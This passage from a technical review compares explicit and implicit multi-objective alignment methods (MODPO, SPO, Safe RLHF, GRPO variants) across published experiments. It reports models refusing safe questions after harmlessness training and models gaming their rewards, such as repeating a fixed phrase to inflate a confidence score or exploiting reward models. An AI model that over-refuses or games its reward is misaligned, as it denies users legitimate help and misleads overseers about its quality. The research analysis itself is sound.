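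The target is still correct for a developer who gives helpfulness 5% of the weight. The ideal difference in implicit reward is 1.9 if the answers are equally helpful, and a helpfulness difference of 2 in either direction only changes it to 1.8 or 2.0. The problem is wasted data. If the safer answer is less helpful by 2, annotators choose it only 12% of the time, so 88% of such pairs contribute almost nothing at the start. If the dataset contains no labels for the safer answer, the pairs barely move the policy towards it.

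Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) overstate the problem in *Unified Preference Optimization* when they conclude from the vanishing gradient that MODPO cannot train the policy if another objective outweighs the labels, because labels in the opposite direction keep their full effect. The smallest positive weights that Zhou and colleagues used were 0.2 for safety and 0.1 for question answering. At 0.2, a difference of 2 produces a margin of 8 and can shrink the gradient factor to 0.0003, yet their safety models remained competitive with multi-objective RLHF.

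Training on the comparisons for the dimension with the largest weight avoids extreme margins. In the example, this reduces the margin from 38 to 0.05 × 2 / 0.95, or about 0.11. Multi-objective RLHF does not need this precaution because it never divides by a weight.

### Rewards that are not preferences

Some objectives are scored by a formula or a classifier and have no human comparisons. Badrinath and colleagues, for example, rewarded answers for being easy to read and not toxic. Their readability reward was 1 for text at or below a fourth-grade reading level and 0 for text at or above a ninth-grade level, and their safety reward came from a toxicity classifier. Standard DPO cannot use such scores directly, but MODPO can include them in its margin. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines preference labels with differences in ratings in a single loss, and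 the labels and ratings can come from different datasets.

MODPO did badly in experiments by Badrinath and colleagues on five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. They checked answers to the most unsafe tenth of the prompts for six kinds of harm. The models' answers were less safe than the dataset's preferred answers in 36.2% of checks before preference training, 46.8% after MODPO and 50.2% after DPO. The average readability reward fell from 0.49 to 0.32 with MODPO and 0.31 with DPO.

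They suggest two reasons. Fewer than 5% of the training answers were unsafe, so the safety reward rarely had anything to distinguish. The labels also often conflicted with the other rewards, since 22.2% of the preferred answers were less safe than the rejected ones and 54.1% were less readable.

Their own method adds a separate term that raises the probability of each answer in the dataset according to its explicit reward, whether or not annotators preferred it. This reduced the safety figure to 28.2%. Readability was 0.51, hardly better than before preference training, so the main gain there was avoiding the damage DPO did. Like MODPO, the method learns only from answers already in the dataset, whereas reinforcement learning could apply the same formulas to new answers.

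### Goals that are not weighted sums

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may not combine linearly. A developer might want to judge each answer by its lower score, so that a very helpful answer cannot make up for being harmful. MODPO's derivation does not work for this goal because it needs to recover the helpfulness reward from the total and the harmlessness reward. A weighted sum always allows this, but a minimum may not. If the harmlessness reward and the minimum are both 2, the helpfulness reward could be 2 or 10. A threshold causes the same problem if every answer below it gets a fixed penalty, because the penalty is the same however helpful the answer was. This is also a derivation, and it rules out the substitution behind MODPO, not every direct method.

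A policy can still represent such a goal. In the earlier example, three answers have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4, so their minimums are 0, 0 and 4. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the balanced answer a probability of 96%. No fixed weighted sum of the scores can produce this policy, because the balanced answer never has the highest total. But a developer with both explicit rewards can compute the minimum for each answer and use it as the margin with random labels.

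The rewards also need a common zero point, which comparisons cannot provide. Suppose A scores 1 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, while B scores 3 and 2. B wins because its minimum is higher, 2 against 1. Adding 3 to every helpfulness score does not change any comparison, but the minimums become 3 for A and 2 for B, so A wins. Shirali and colleagues proved a related result for groups of people. Under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. Explicit reward models trained on comparisons also have this problem. The safe and unsafe labels in *Safe RLHF* fix the zero point for harmlessness, but helpfulness would need something similar.

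Goals for average rewards are easier to represent. If a developer wants to maximise the smaller of two average rewards, minus the KL penalty, some weighted sum of the rewards has the same ideal policy. In the three-answer example, the weights are equal by symmetry. The same holds for a limit on average harm, provided that some policy keeps average harm strictly below the limit. Once the developer knows the right weight, they can use MODPO to train towards the same target as constrained RLHF. Finding that weight requires measuring the policy's own answers, and a fixed preference dataset does not provide those measurements.

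Some methods search for the weights automatically. *Projection Optimization* (2025) turns a non-linear goal into a series of weighted-sum problems, and one version works without explicit reward models.

A non-linear goal is easy to compute from explicit rewards but can still be hard to optimise. Ambadkar and colleagues tried several non-linear combinations inside PPO and found that all of them made training worse, because the usual clipping limits no longer suited the transformed updates. In *C-MORAL* (2026), however, which trained language models to modify molecules, non-linear combinations of the rewards gave steadier training than a plain average. The results may differ because *C-MORAL* combined the scores, whereas one of the failed PPO variants combined the separate training losses.

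## Experiments that compare explicit and implicit methods directly

Lou and colleagues base their claim about explicit reward models on a single experiment. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using SPO, two kinds of RLHF and four simpler uses of DPO, and had GPT-4 score the answers. SPO beat both RLHF methods on all four test sets at both model sizes, but the methods also differed in ways other than their use of explicit rewards.

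### The SPO experiment

The training data were 26,878 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which Lou and colleagues altered to make helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more (*SPO*, first version; Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Wherever one answer was harmless and the other harmful, they replaced the harmless one with a fixed refusal: "Sorry, but as an AI assistant, I cannot provide any information on this." They labelled the harmful answer as more helpful. This changed 19% of the pairs, so about 5,100 pairs contain the same refusal, always labelled as the more harmless and less helpful answer.

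SPO fine-tuned the model for two epochs on helpfulness and then two on harmlessness. The two RLHF baselines were Safe RLHF, which adjusts the penalty on harm during training, and RLHF with reward shaping, which adds the scores for the two dimensions with a fixed weight. There were four DPO baselines. One used only the helpfulness rankings, and another used only the harmlessness rankings. DPO-Mix merges the two rankings into one, and sequential DPO is SPO without the term that protects the first dimension.

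The table shows SPO's win rate against each method, so a higher number means the other method did worse. HH-helpful (2,300 questions) and AlpacaEval (805) test helpfulness, while HH-harmless (2,300) and SafeRLHF (300) test harmlessness.

| Size | Test set | Safe RLHF | RLHF, reward shaping | DPO-Mix | Sequential DPO | DPO, helpful only | DPO, harmless only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HH-helpful | 77.7% | 80.8% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
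| 7B | AlpacaEval | 64.9% | 67.6% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 47.7% | 68.6% |
| 7B | HH-harmless | 58.1% | 58.0% | 57.7% | 41.9% | 63.3% | 48.1% |
| 7B | SafeRLHF | 55.8% | 56.5% | 55.4% | 40.5% | 65.8% | 46.3% |
| 13B | HH-helpful | 82.8% | 85.3% | 59.9% | 81.5% | 47.2% | 64.0% |
| 13B | AlpacaEval | 74.4% | 73.4% | 59.0% | 81.5% | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| 13B | HH-harmless | 53.1% | 75.0% | 58.6% | 57.5% | 76.1% | 51.8% |
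| 13B | SafeRLHF | 51.3% | 78.9% | 60.0% | 54.3% | 77.6% | 51.0% |

SPO's lead over Safe RLHF is large on helpfulness and small on harmlessness. With only 300 questions in the SafeRLHF set, sampling error alone can move a win rate by nearly 6 percentage points either way, so the 51.3% win rate on harmlessness is indistinguishable from a tie.

The scoring also means that "harmlessness" here covers more than safety. GPT-4 Turbo rated each answer from 1 to 5 on understanding of the request, helpfulness, language and safety. On the harmlessness sets, Lou and colleagues left out the helpfulness rating and averaged the other three, so safety makes up only a third of the score. A blunt refusal rated 5 for safety, 3 for language and 2 for understanding would average 3.3, less than a riskier answer rated 4 on all three.

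This probably happened to sequential DPO. At 13B it always gave extremely simple, harmless answers, but SPO still beat it on both harmlessness sets. The RLHF models may have lost in the same way, but there is no way to tell without their separate safety ratings.

On 1,450 pairs, the GPT-4 judge agreed with human annotators 99.5% of the time about safety but only 63.7% about helpfulness. A systematic bias in the judge could explain SPO's large lead on helpfulness, for example if it scored longer answers higher despite its instructions to ignore length. Random disagreement cannot explain the lead, because it would pull win rates towards 50%.

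### No measure of stability

Lou and colleagues infer instability from these win rates, but they had already stated it as a fact when discussing earlier work. The first version of their paper, including the appendices, has training curves comparing SPO with sequential DPO but none for either RLHF baseline, and it does not compare several runs.

The win rates do not support the inference either. At 7B, SPO beat DPO-Mix by a wider margin than it beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness sets, and by about the same margin on harmlessness. If one method's poor result were enough to reject its type of reward, DPO-Mix's result would count against implicit rewards.

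A more likely reason is that DPO-Mix merges its labels by putting harmlessness first and choosing the winner at random when both answers are harmless. This discards the helpfulness ranking on the pairs where the model could safely learn from it. Safe RLHF may also have lost for reasons unrelated to its reward models. At 13B, the order on helpfulness reverses, and DPO-Mix comes much closer to SPO than Safe RLHF does.

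The two RLHF baselines also differ. On the harmlessness sets at 13B, SPO's win rate was 22 to 28 points higher against reward shaping than against Safe RLHF. Both baselines use explicit rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, so explicit rewards cannot explain this gap. It must come from how the methods combine the scores, their other settings, or chance differences between runs.

Poorly chosen settings could well explain the result, because Lou and colleagues ran both RLHF methods with the default configuration. They mostly used recommended settings for DPO too, but constrained PPO has many more settings that can be chosen badly, including those for the value network and the speed at which the penalty on harm changes. Defaults that suit ordinary preference data may not suit a dataset in which a fifth of the pairs contain the same refusal.

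Lou and colleagues compared SPO with RLHF only on that altered dataset. When they trained on the original data, they compared SPO only with sequential DPO and the existing models Alpaca, Vicuna and Mistral. SPO won 48.8% to 60.4% of comparisons with Mistral, which has a stronger base model. This is a respectable result, but it provides no evidence about explicit rewards.

The helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 67.1% of helpfulness labels and 37.1% of harmlessness labels, while the harmlessness reward model correctly predicted 71.0% of harmlessness labels and 35.4% of helpfulness labels. Both models learned something about their own dimension, and their low accuracy on the other shows how strongly the two sets of labels conflicted.

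Averaging the two networks' parameters produced a reward model that was right about half the time on each dimension. Safe RLHF instead keeps both models and combines their scores, so the merged model's failure does not explain its results. No single score could do well on both dimensions here anyway, because any ranking of a pair with opposite labels gets one right and the other wrong.

### Removing the protection for earlier dimensions

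The clearest sign of unstable training in the paper comes from SPO, an implicit method. Lou and colleagues varied $\alpha$, which sets how strongly SPO protects helpfulness while it trains on harmlessness, and scored the finished 7B models with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
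| Harmlessness reward | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.05 increased the helpfulness reward by 5.11 and lowered harmlessness by 0.99. Raising it further to 0.7 increased helpfulness by only another 0.60 and lowered harmlessness by another 2.72. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 barely changes the ideal weights, so a smooth trade-off cannot explain the initial jump in helpfulness.

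The inserted refusals may be part of the explanation. If a refusal's implicit reward for helpfulness ended round one 10 points below the other answer's, the protective term would reduce that pair's starting weight in round two from 0.5 to 0.27 at $\alpha = 0.1$. But it would reduce the weight only to 0.38 at $\alpha = 0.05$, and most of the improvement had already appeared at that value.

The problem at $\alpha = 0$ shows up in how often the model refused safe questions. Lou and colleagues asked the models 200 such questions from AlpacaEval. After one epoch on harmlessness, sequential DPO refused 62.5% of them. The rate fell to 30.5% after the second epoch, then rose to 46.0% by the fifth. SPO refused none at any point. Training with an implicit reward can therefore be unstable from one epoch to the next, but SPO's change to the loss prevented this.

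Forgetting also occurred on the original data, without the inserted refusals. After training on harmlessness and then helpfulness, SPO beat sequential DPO in about 76% of comparisons on the harmlessness sets, but in only 53% to 56% on helpfulness.

Lou and colleagues also tested four dimensions in an artificial task, but without Safe RLHF as an explicit baseline, because its official code supports only two dimensions. For each dimension, the preferred answers contained a particular marker, and an ideal model would include all four markers. SPO included all four in 50.3% of its answers, and sequential DPO in none.

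MODPO also scored 0%, though it is an implicit method. Lou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data in which the preferences agree on all four dimensions. In principle, the MODPO loss does not need such data, since the margin supplies the rewards for the other dimensions. The margin models or the implementation may have caused the failure.

The differences were smaller with real labels. On HelpSteer2, where answers are rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity, SPO won between 55% and 58% of comparisons with sequential DPO on the first three dimensions and 49.4% on verbosity, the last dimension trained.

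### MODPO against multi-objective RLHF

Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training models with MODPO and multi-objective RLHF under several weightings of the objectives and comparing the whole Pareto fronts. This way, a method would not look worse merely because it produced a different trade-off.

The safety experiments used 10,000 preference pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. One version replaced the human labels with labels from two published reward models and used the same two models to score the trained policies. The true reward was therefore known, but the RLHF runs could not train on it directly and had to learn their own reward models from the relabelled pairs.

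At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO's front was at least as good as RLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while RLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning finds harmless answers easily because a refusal is enough, whereas helpful answers take more exploration. At $\beta = 0.1$, models trained with the two methods moved about equally far from the reference model for the same reward. At $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO had a larger lead, but its models also moved somewhat further from the reference model.

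Zhou and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the original human labels. They used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness and GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness, and MODPO again had the better Pareto front. They did not ask people to evaluate the results.

The second task was long-form question answering, where models write answers from Wikipedia passages. Zhou and colleagues combined overall human preference with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO beat RLHF in all three combinations at similar distances from the reference model. RLHF should have had an advantage, because the reward models it trained on also scored the finished policies. RLHF therefore scored lower because PPO raised its own training rewards less than MODPO did, not because the training and evaluation rewards differed.

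Best-of-$n$ sampling supports this reading. Picking the highest-scoring of 12 answers gave much better scores than either trained method. Zhou and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the same reward models select and evaluate the answers, but RLHF also trained on those scores. The starting model could already produce better answers, and the reward models could identify them, but PPO did not make them typical.

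Zhou and colleagues suspect that combining the discrete scores for relevance and accuracy with a continuous preference score made PPO's gradients noisier. The gap was smaller but still present for completeness, whose score is also continuous.

Poor tuning is another possible reason. The published settings give one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁴, for every method, although PPO and a classification loss may not work best at the same rate. The RLHF reward models may also have been weak. They are described as linear projections from the fine-tuned model's embeddings, and if only the projection was trained, they would be the kind of weak reward model that in theory puts RLHF at a disadvantage.

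The evidence on compute is clearer. Training one model for the safety task took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. For question answering, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0. Training six models for a safety front would therefore take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with RLHF. MODPO also needs a margin model, but the same one works for every set of weights. These savings do not show that MODPO is more stable, but they let a developer try about three MODPO settings with the compute needed for one RLHF run.

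Zhou and colleagues compare MODPO's stability only with DPO's. The two methods had similar training accuracy on the preference pairs, which suggests that adding the margin to DPO's loss does not disrupt training. They call MODPO more stable than multi-objective RLHF but show no training curves for PPO.

Their fronts could not reveal instability either. They tested each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results that were on a front. This is a reasonable way to compare the best results each method can reach, but a run that did well early and then collapsed would appear only at its best.

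### Keeping the reward models and changing the training

If explicit rewards caused multi-objective RLHF's problems, methods that keep those rewards but replace reinforcement learning should also do badly. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three objectives. They trained MODPO on randomly labelled pairs, so it learned about quality only from the explicit rewards for relevance, accuracy and completeness that multi-objective RLHF also used. MODPO's Pareto front still dominated that of multi-objective RLHF.

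In that test, the explicit rewards were good enough for a classification loss to beat PPO. The cause of PPO's lower scores must lie elsewhere, but the test does not isolate the loss, because MODPO learned from fixed answers while PPO wrote new ones as it trained. (Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy and completeness hardly conflicted, since copying from the source passages improved both. They replaced completeness with human preference in a second test, and MODPO won that by a large margin too.)

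Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, came closer to isolating the effect of the loss. Their method, MO-ODPO, draws a random set of weights and writes them into the prompt, for example 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The current policy generates two answers, and an explicit reward model for each objective scores them. The answer with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. Because the weights are part of the prompt, one model learns many trade-offs.

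The most useful baseline also puts the weights in the prompt and scores fresh answers with the same reward models, but it trains with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Gupta and colleagues trained both methods for two epochs with the same batch size and learning rate. They also chose the distribution of weights that worked best for each method, which was the same for both. They scaled all rewards to roughly the range from 0 to 1, which removes much of the problem of unequal scales.

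Experiments with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compared MO-ODPO with REINFORCE on dialogue, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summarisation, with rewards for quality and factual consistency. In every case, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated REINFORCE's, and changing the weights in the prompt had a more even effect on MO-ODPO's answers.

Because a policy can exploit the reward models it trains on, Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO won more often than every baseline, by 3% to 15%. Its win rate was lowest against REINFORCE, which used reinforcement learning to train on several explicit rewards. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter, but not enormously.

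Even this comparison is not perfectly controlled, because both methods used a KL constant of 0.01 but it does not have the same effect in each. MO-ODPO labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner even if its lead is tiny. Since the label for that pair is always the same, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities widens. Under REINFORCE, widening that gap adds little to the expected reward. MO-ODPO may therefore have reached higher rewards partly by moving further from the reference model, and the fronts don't show that distance because they plot only the two rewards.

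MO-ODPO keeps only the order of the two weighted scores, so it discards the size of the difference, as GRPO does when it normalises a group of two. In this comparison it still beat an algorithm that uses the scores themselves, so losing that information is evidently not always harmful.

Gupta and colleagues also trained separate models for each reward, some with reinforcement learning and some with online DPO, and averaged their parameters to get intermediate trade-offs. The online DPO models scored higher on each individual reward than any other method in the study. Online DPO therefore outperformed reinforcement learning even with one reward model, so its advantage cannot come only from the number of reward models.

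However, a DPO loss does not guarantee smooth training on several objectives. In the dialogue task, when MO-ODPO mostly sampled extreme weights, the policy collapsed into two modes and could write helpful answers or harmless ones but not balance the two. In summarisation, sampling mostly balanced weights made the answers cluster around one trade-off, whatever the prompt asked for. Choosing a better distribution of weights avoided both problems.

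*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) suggests why a DPO loss might be easier to optimise. PPO and GRPO estimate how good a response is from noisy samples, while DPO adjusts the relation between two given responses towards a target that can be computed without noise. However, no theorem establishes how much a lower DPO loss will raise the expected reward.

Developers can also use explicit scores without reinforcement learning or repeated sampling. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for research agents, which search for information over many steps and are expensive to train online. A language model scores several attempts at each task for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gives four pairs, and ordinary DPO trains on about 21,000 such pairs. The scores are as explicit as those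 of a trained reward model, although they come from a general model acting as a judge.

### Comparisons of PPO and DPO on one objective

The debate over PPO and DPO began with single objectives, and the 2024 studies do not support a general preference for DPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) summarises their findings. Xu and colleagues found that DPO's performance dropped more than PPO's when the training data differed from the base model's usual output. Ivison and colleagues, among others, found that DPO was more sensitive to data quality and that selecting good samples improved it considerably.

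Both findings suggest that DPO would have trouble with the data in the SPO experiment, where the same refusal appears in a fifth of the pairs, and sequential DPO did. They do not explain why Safe RLHF did worse than SPO, which makes poor settings a more plausible explanation.

More recent studies control more of the conditions. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares several DPO variants with a hybrid that first trains an explicit preference model and then trains the policy to match that model's probabilities. Every method starts from the same 2.8-billion-parameter model and, unless otherwise stated, uses the same hyperparameters. These shared settings remove one source of bias, but they can still favour whichever method best suits the chosen hyperparameters.

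*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) is better suited to finding causes. Starting from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, it varies the loss, the number of responses per prompt, whether the responses are old or fresh, and whether the reward model is the true one or a learned one. With fresh responses, one of its losses is equivalent to the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, so explicit and implicit methods are not sharply separated. The study covers only one objective. Applying the same design to several rewards, with each method tuned separately and run with several random seeds, would test Lou and colleagues' claim much more directly than their own experiment did.

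## Experiments on reinforcement learning with several rewards

Comparisons between multi-objective RLHF and DPO usually change the loss, the data and the settings together. To test whether several rewards destabilise reinforcement learning, researchers can instead fix the rewards and the starting model and vary only how the algorithm combines the scores. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use GRPO. Many of their rewards are fixed rules, such as a token limit, so reward modelling cannot be the cause if training on one of them fails.

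### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing advantages: GRPO on the sum of the rewards, GRPO on the same sum without dividing by the standard deviation, and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. The model had to call the right external functions in a prescribed format. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tools, parameters and values matched the correct calls. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and repeated the training five times. The table shows average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test of tool use.

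| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The different ranges of the two rewards probably explain why the model never learned the format when advantages were not divided by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses have the right format and all four are equally correct. Without the division, their advantages are ±0.5. If two responses instead score 3 on correctness and two score −3, the advantages are ±3, so that group has six times as much weight in the policy update. With the division, the advantages are ±0.87 in both cases. However, *AMDKernelVault*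 stopped a collapse by removing the same division, so neither choice is safe for every set of rewards.

Ordinary GRPO worked well with the two rewards here, raising the smaller model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. GDPO raised it by less than 3 points more, but its five runs varied more in how many steps they took to learn the format. Liu and colleagues found that GDPO sometimes failed to converge without its last step, which normalises the advantages over the whole batch.

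### Correct answers against short ones

In their mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. They used two competing rewards, one giving 1 for a correct final answer and the other giving 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens.

With both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. Correctness then recovered, more so with GDPO. After about 400 steps with GRPO, correctness began to fall again, and the longest response in each batch grew sharply. Since the length reward was already close to its maximum, the model was getting worse at its training objective rather than trading correctness for brevity. GDPO avoided this decline.

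Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between GRPO and GDPO to the distinctions that GRPO loses when it normalises the sum of the rewards. GDPO's heavy penalty on rare failures may also explain it, because the penalty strongly discourages the long responses that GRPO failed to control. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because GDPO both preserves the distinctions and penalises rare failures more heavily.

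After training, they tested the models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), this time allowing up to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | over 4,000 tokens | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
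| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | over 4,000 tokens | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap of 6.3 points for the smallest model is about two problems. That model also did better with GDPO on four other mathematics tests. For the two larger models, neither method was clearly better on those four tests. GRPO was more accurate in four of the eight comparisons and GDPO in three, always by less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs for tool calling but not for mathematics, so such small differences are hard to interpret.

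### What the weights pay for

All three models lost accuracy on AIME with both algorithms. This could have happened even if training was stable, because the summed reward gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time with a long response and 20% of the time with a short one. The long response gets an average reward of 0.6 and the short one gets 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the policy that maximizes the reward gives short answers, even though 80% of them are wrong.

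Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward when training DeepSeek-R1-7B. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. They conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward regardless of the weights.

A simpler explanation, at least for GRPO, is that a long response increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the weight on length. At a weight of 0.5, that takes a gain of more than 50 percentage points, which is likely to be possible on few problems. In the example the gain is 40 points, so the best policy switches to long answers as the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25. GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so its thresholds are different.

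A better remedy was to give the length reward only when the answer was correct. The short response in the example then has an average reward of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the long one's 0.6, even with equal weights. If the model solves a problem equally often with short and long responses, the short response still gets twice the reward. The condition therefore loosens the length limit on hard problems and keeps it on easy ones.

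With this change, the 7B model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, up from 53.1% without the change and 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of its answers went over the length limit. With GRPO, the change raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, with 29.2% of answers over the limit, but lowered it by about one point on three of the other four tests. The change also made the reward weights useful for controlling the model's behavior. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditional length reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily under both algorithms.

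In their last experiment, on programming problems, they started with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for a short, fully correct program, then added a third for code that runs without errors. With the third reward, GRPO produced a smaller share of faulty programs on all four test sets, for instance 3.9% instead of 14.1% on CodeContests, and its pass rate rose on three of them. These results should have been worse if more rewards made GRPO less stable. However, overlong answers became more common on three of the four sets. The rewards mostly favour the same programs, since a program that crashes cannot pass its tests, and the third probably gave the model an easier first step. With three rewards, GDPO's pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's, and it had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on every set.

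### Two rewards can be steadier than one

*Two is better than one* reports a more direct test of whether a second reward destabilises training. One reward measures how many of the model's other attempts at a problem reach the same final answer, and the other measures how confident the model is in each token. Neither uses correct answers or human judgements.

Each reward failed when Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on it alone. With the agreement reward, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.8% to 0% between steps 120 and 140. The model wrote long responses that ended in the same few answers. With the confidence reward, accuracy peaked at 72.9% after 40 steps and reached 0% by step 200. The model had learned to repeatedly announce a step-by-step solution without giving an answer, since repeating a fixed phrase is an easy way to increase confidence.

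Training on both rewards kept accuracy between 65% and 73% until step 200. Accuracy then collapsed too, falling from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. Each reward temporarily limits exploitation of the other, because empty phrases receive no agreement reward and rambling responses receive little confidence reward. An extra penalty on the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the model's loss of variety prevented the collapse, leaving accuracy at 64.9% after 340 steps. A similar penalty did not stabilize training on the confidence reward alone, so the agreement reward also contributed to stability.

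The same researchers tested the order of normalisation, using both rewards and the extra penalty throughout. The prompts, optimiser and random seeds stayed the same.

| | Peak accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy at step 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise each reward, then add | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Add the rewards, then normalise | 69.4% | 46.5% |

They also measured how strongly each reward influenced the token probabilities. The confidence reward's influence was 10 to 20 times as strong as the agreement reward's when the rewards were added before normalisation, but about the same when each was normalised separately. This is good evidence for the unequal-scales mechanism, because they measured the proposed cause as well as the result. However, they ran each method only once, and the 21-point gap at step 280 would be more convincing with repeated runs.

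### Weights that follow the training

Separate normalisation gives every reward the same influence even after the model has nearly mastered one of them. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, adjust the weights during training instead. They divide each reward's standard deviation by its mean over the batch, a ratio called the coefficient of variation, and make the weights proportional to it:

$$w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}{\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}$$

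For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate $p$, the ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A reward that 95% of responses earn has a ratio of 0.23 and one that 20% earn has a ratio of 2, so their weights are 0.10 and 0.90. This weighting counteracts GDPO's tendency to penalize a rare failure on an almost constant reward.

On the tool-calling task, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while format was still improving, and the moving weights helped the model learn the format sooner. The effect on final accuracy was small, as the results on a newer version of the same leaderboard show:

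| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with moving weights | GDPO | GDPO with moving weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.25% | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.57% | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

For the larger model, GRPO beat GDPO, the reverse of what Liu et al. found with the same training data. He et al. averaged four evaluations of each model, which reduces the effect of randomness in the answers but not in the training. The scores differ by about one point, so the order could easily be due to chance.

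They also trained the smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, with a language model scoring each summary from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness. The total score rose from 14.69 before training to 18.20 with GRPO and 18.80 with GDPO, and moving weights raised these to 18.80 and 19.07. Ordinary GRPO on the sum of the two scores worked well here, but the same language model was the judge of the finished summaries, so the test would not detect any habit that the judge overrates.

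The coefficient of variation is hard to use with reward models that learn from comparisons, because their scores have no fixed zero point and adding a constant to all of them changes the coefficient. Scores with a mean and a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of 1; after adding 9 to each, it is 0.1. He and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest measuring scores from the lowest one in the batch, but the weights then depend on a single bad response. Their method adds little computation, though. It increased the time per step by less than 3%, whereas a rival method that computes a separate gradient for each reward made a step 2.6 to 2.9 times as long.

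### When the scores come from trained models

Experiments with rule-based rewards cannot show whether learned reward models make the problem worse. Ichihara and colleagues partly addressed this question in machine translation by combining BLEURT, a trained network that scores translation quality, with a separate readability score. GRPO made the Japanese translations more readable but lowered the BLEURT score for all three starting models, for example from 0.65 to 0.60 with Llama. The model that stopped writing Japanese altogether was an extreme case of this trade-off.

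To judge overall quality, they had GPT-4o mini compare the trained models' translations with those of the starting models. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's translation.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
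| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
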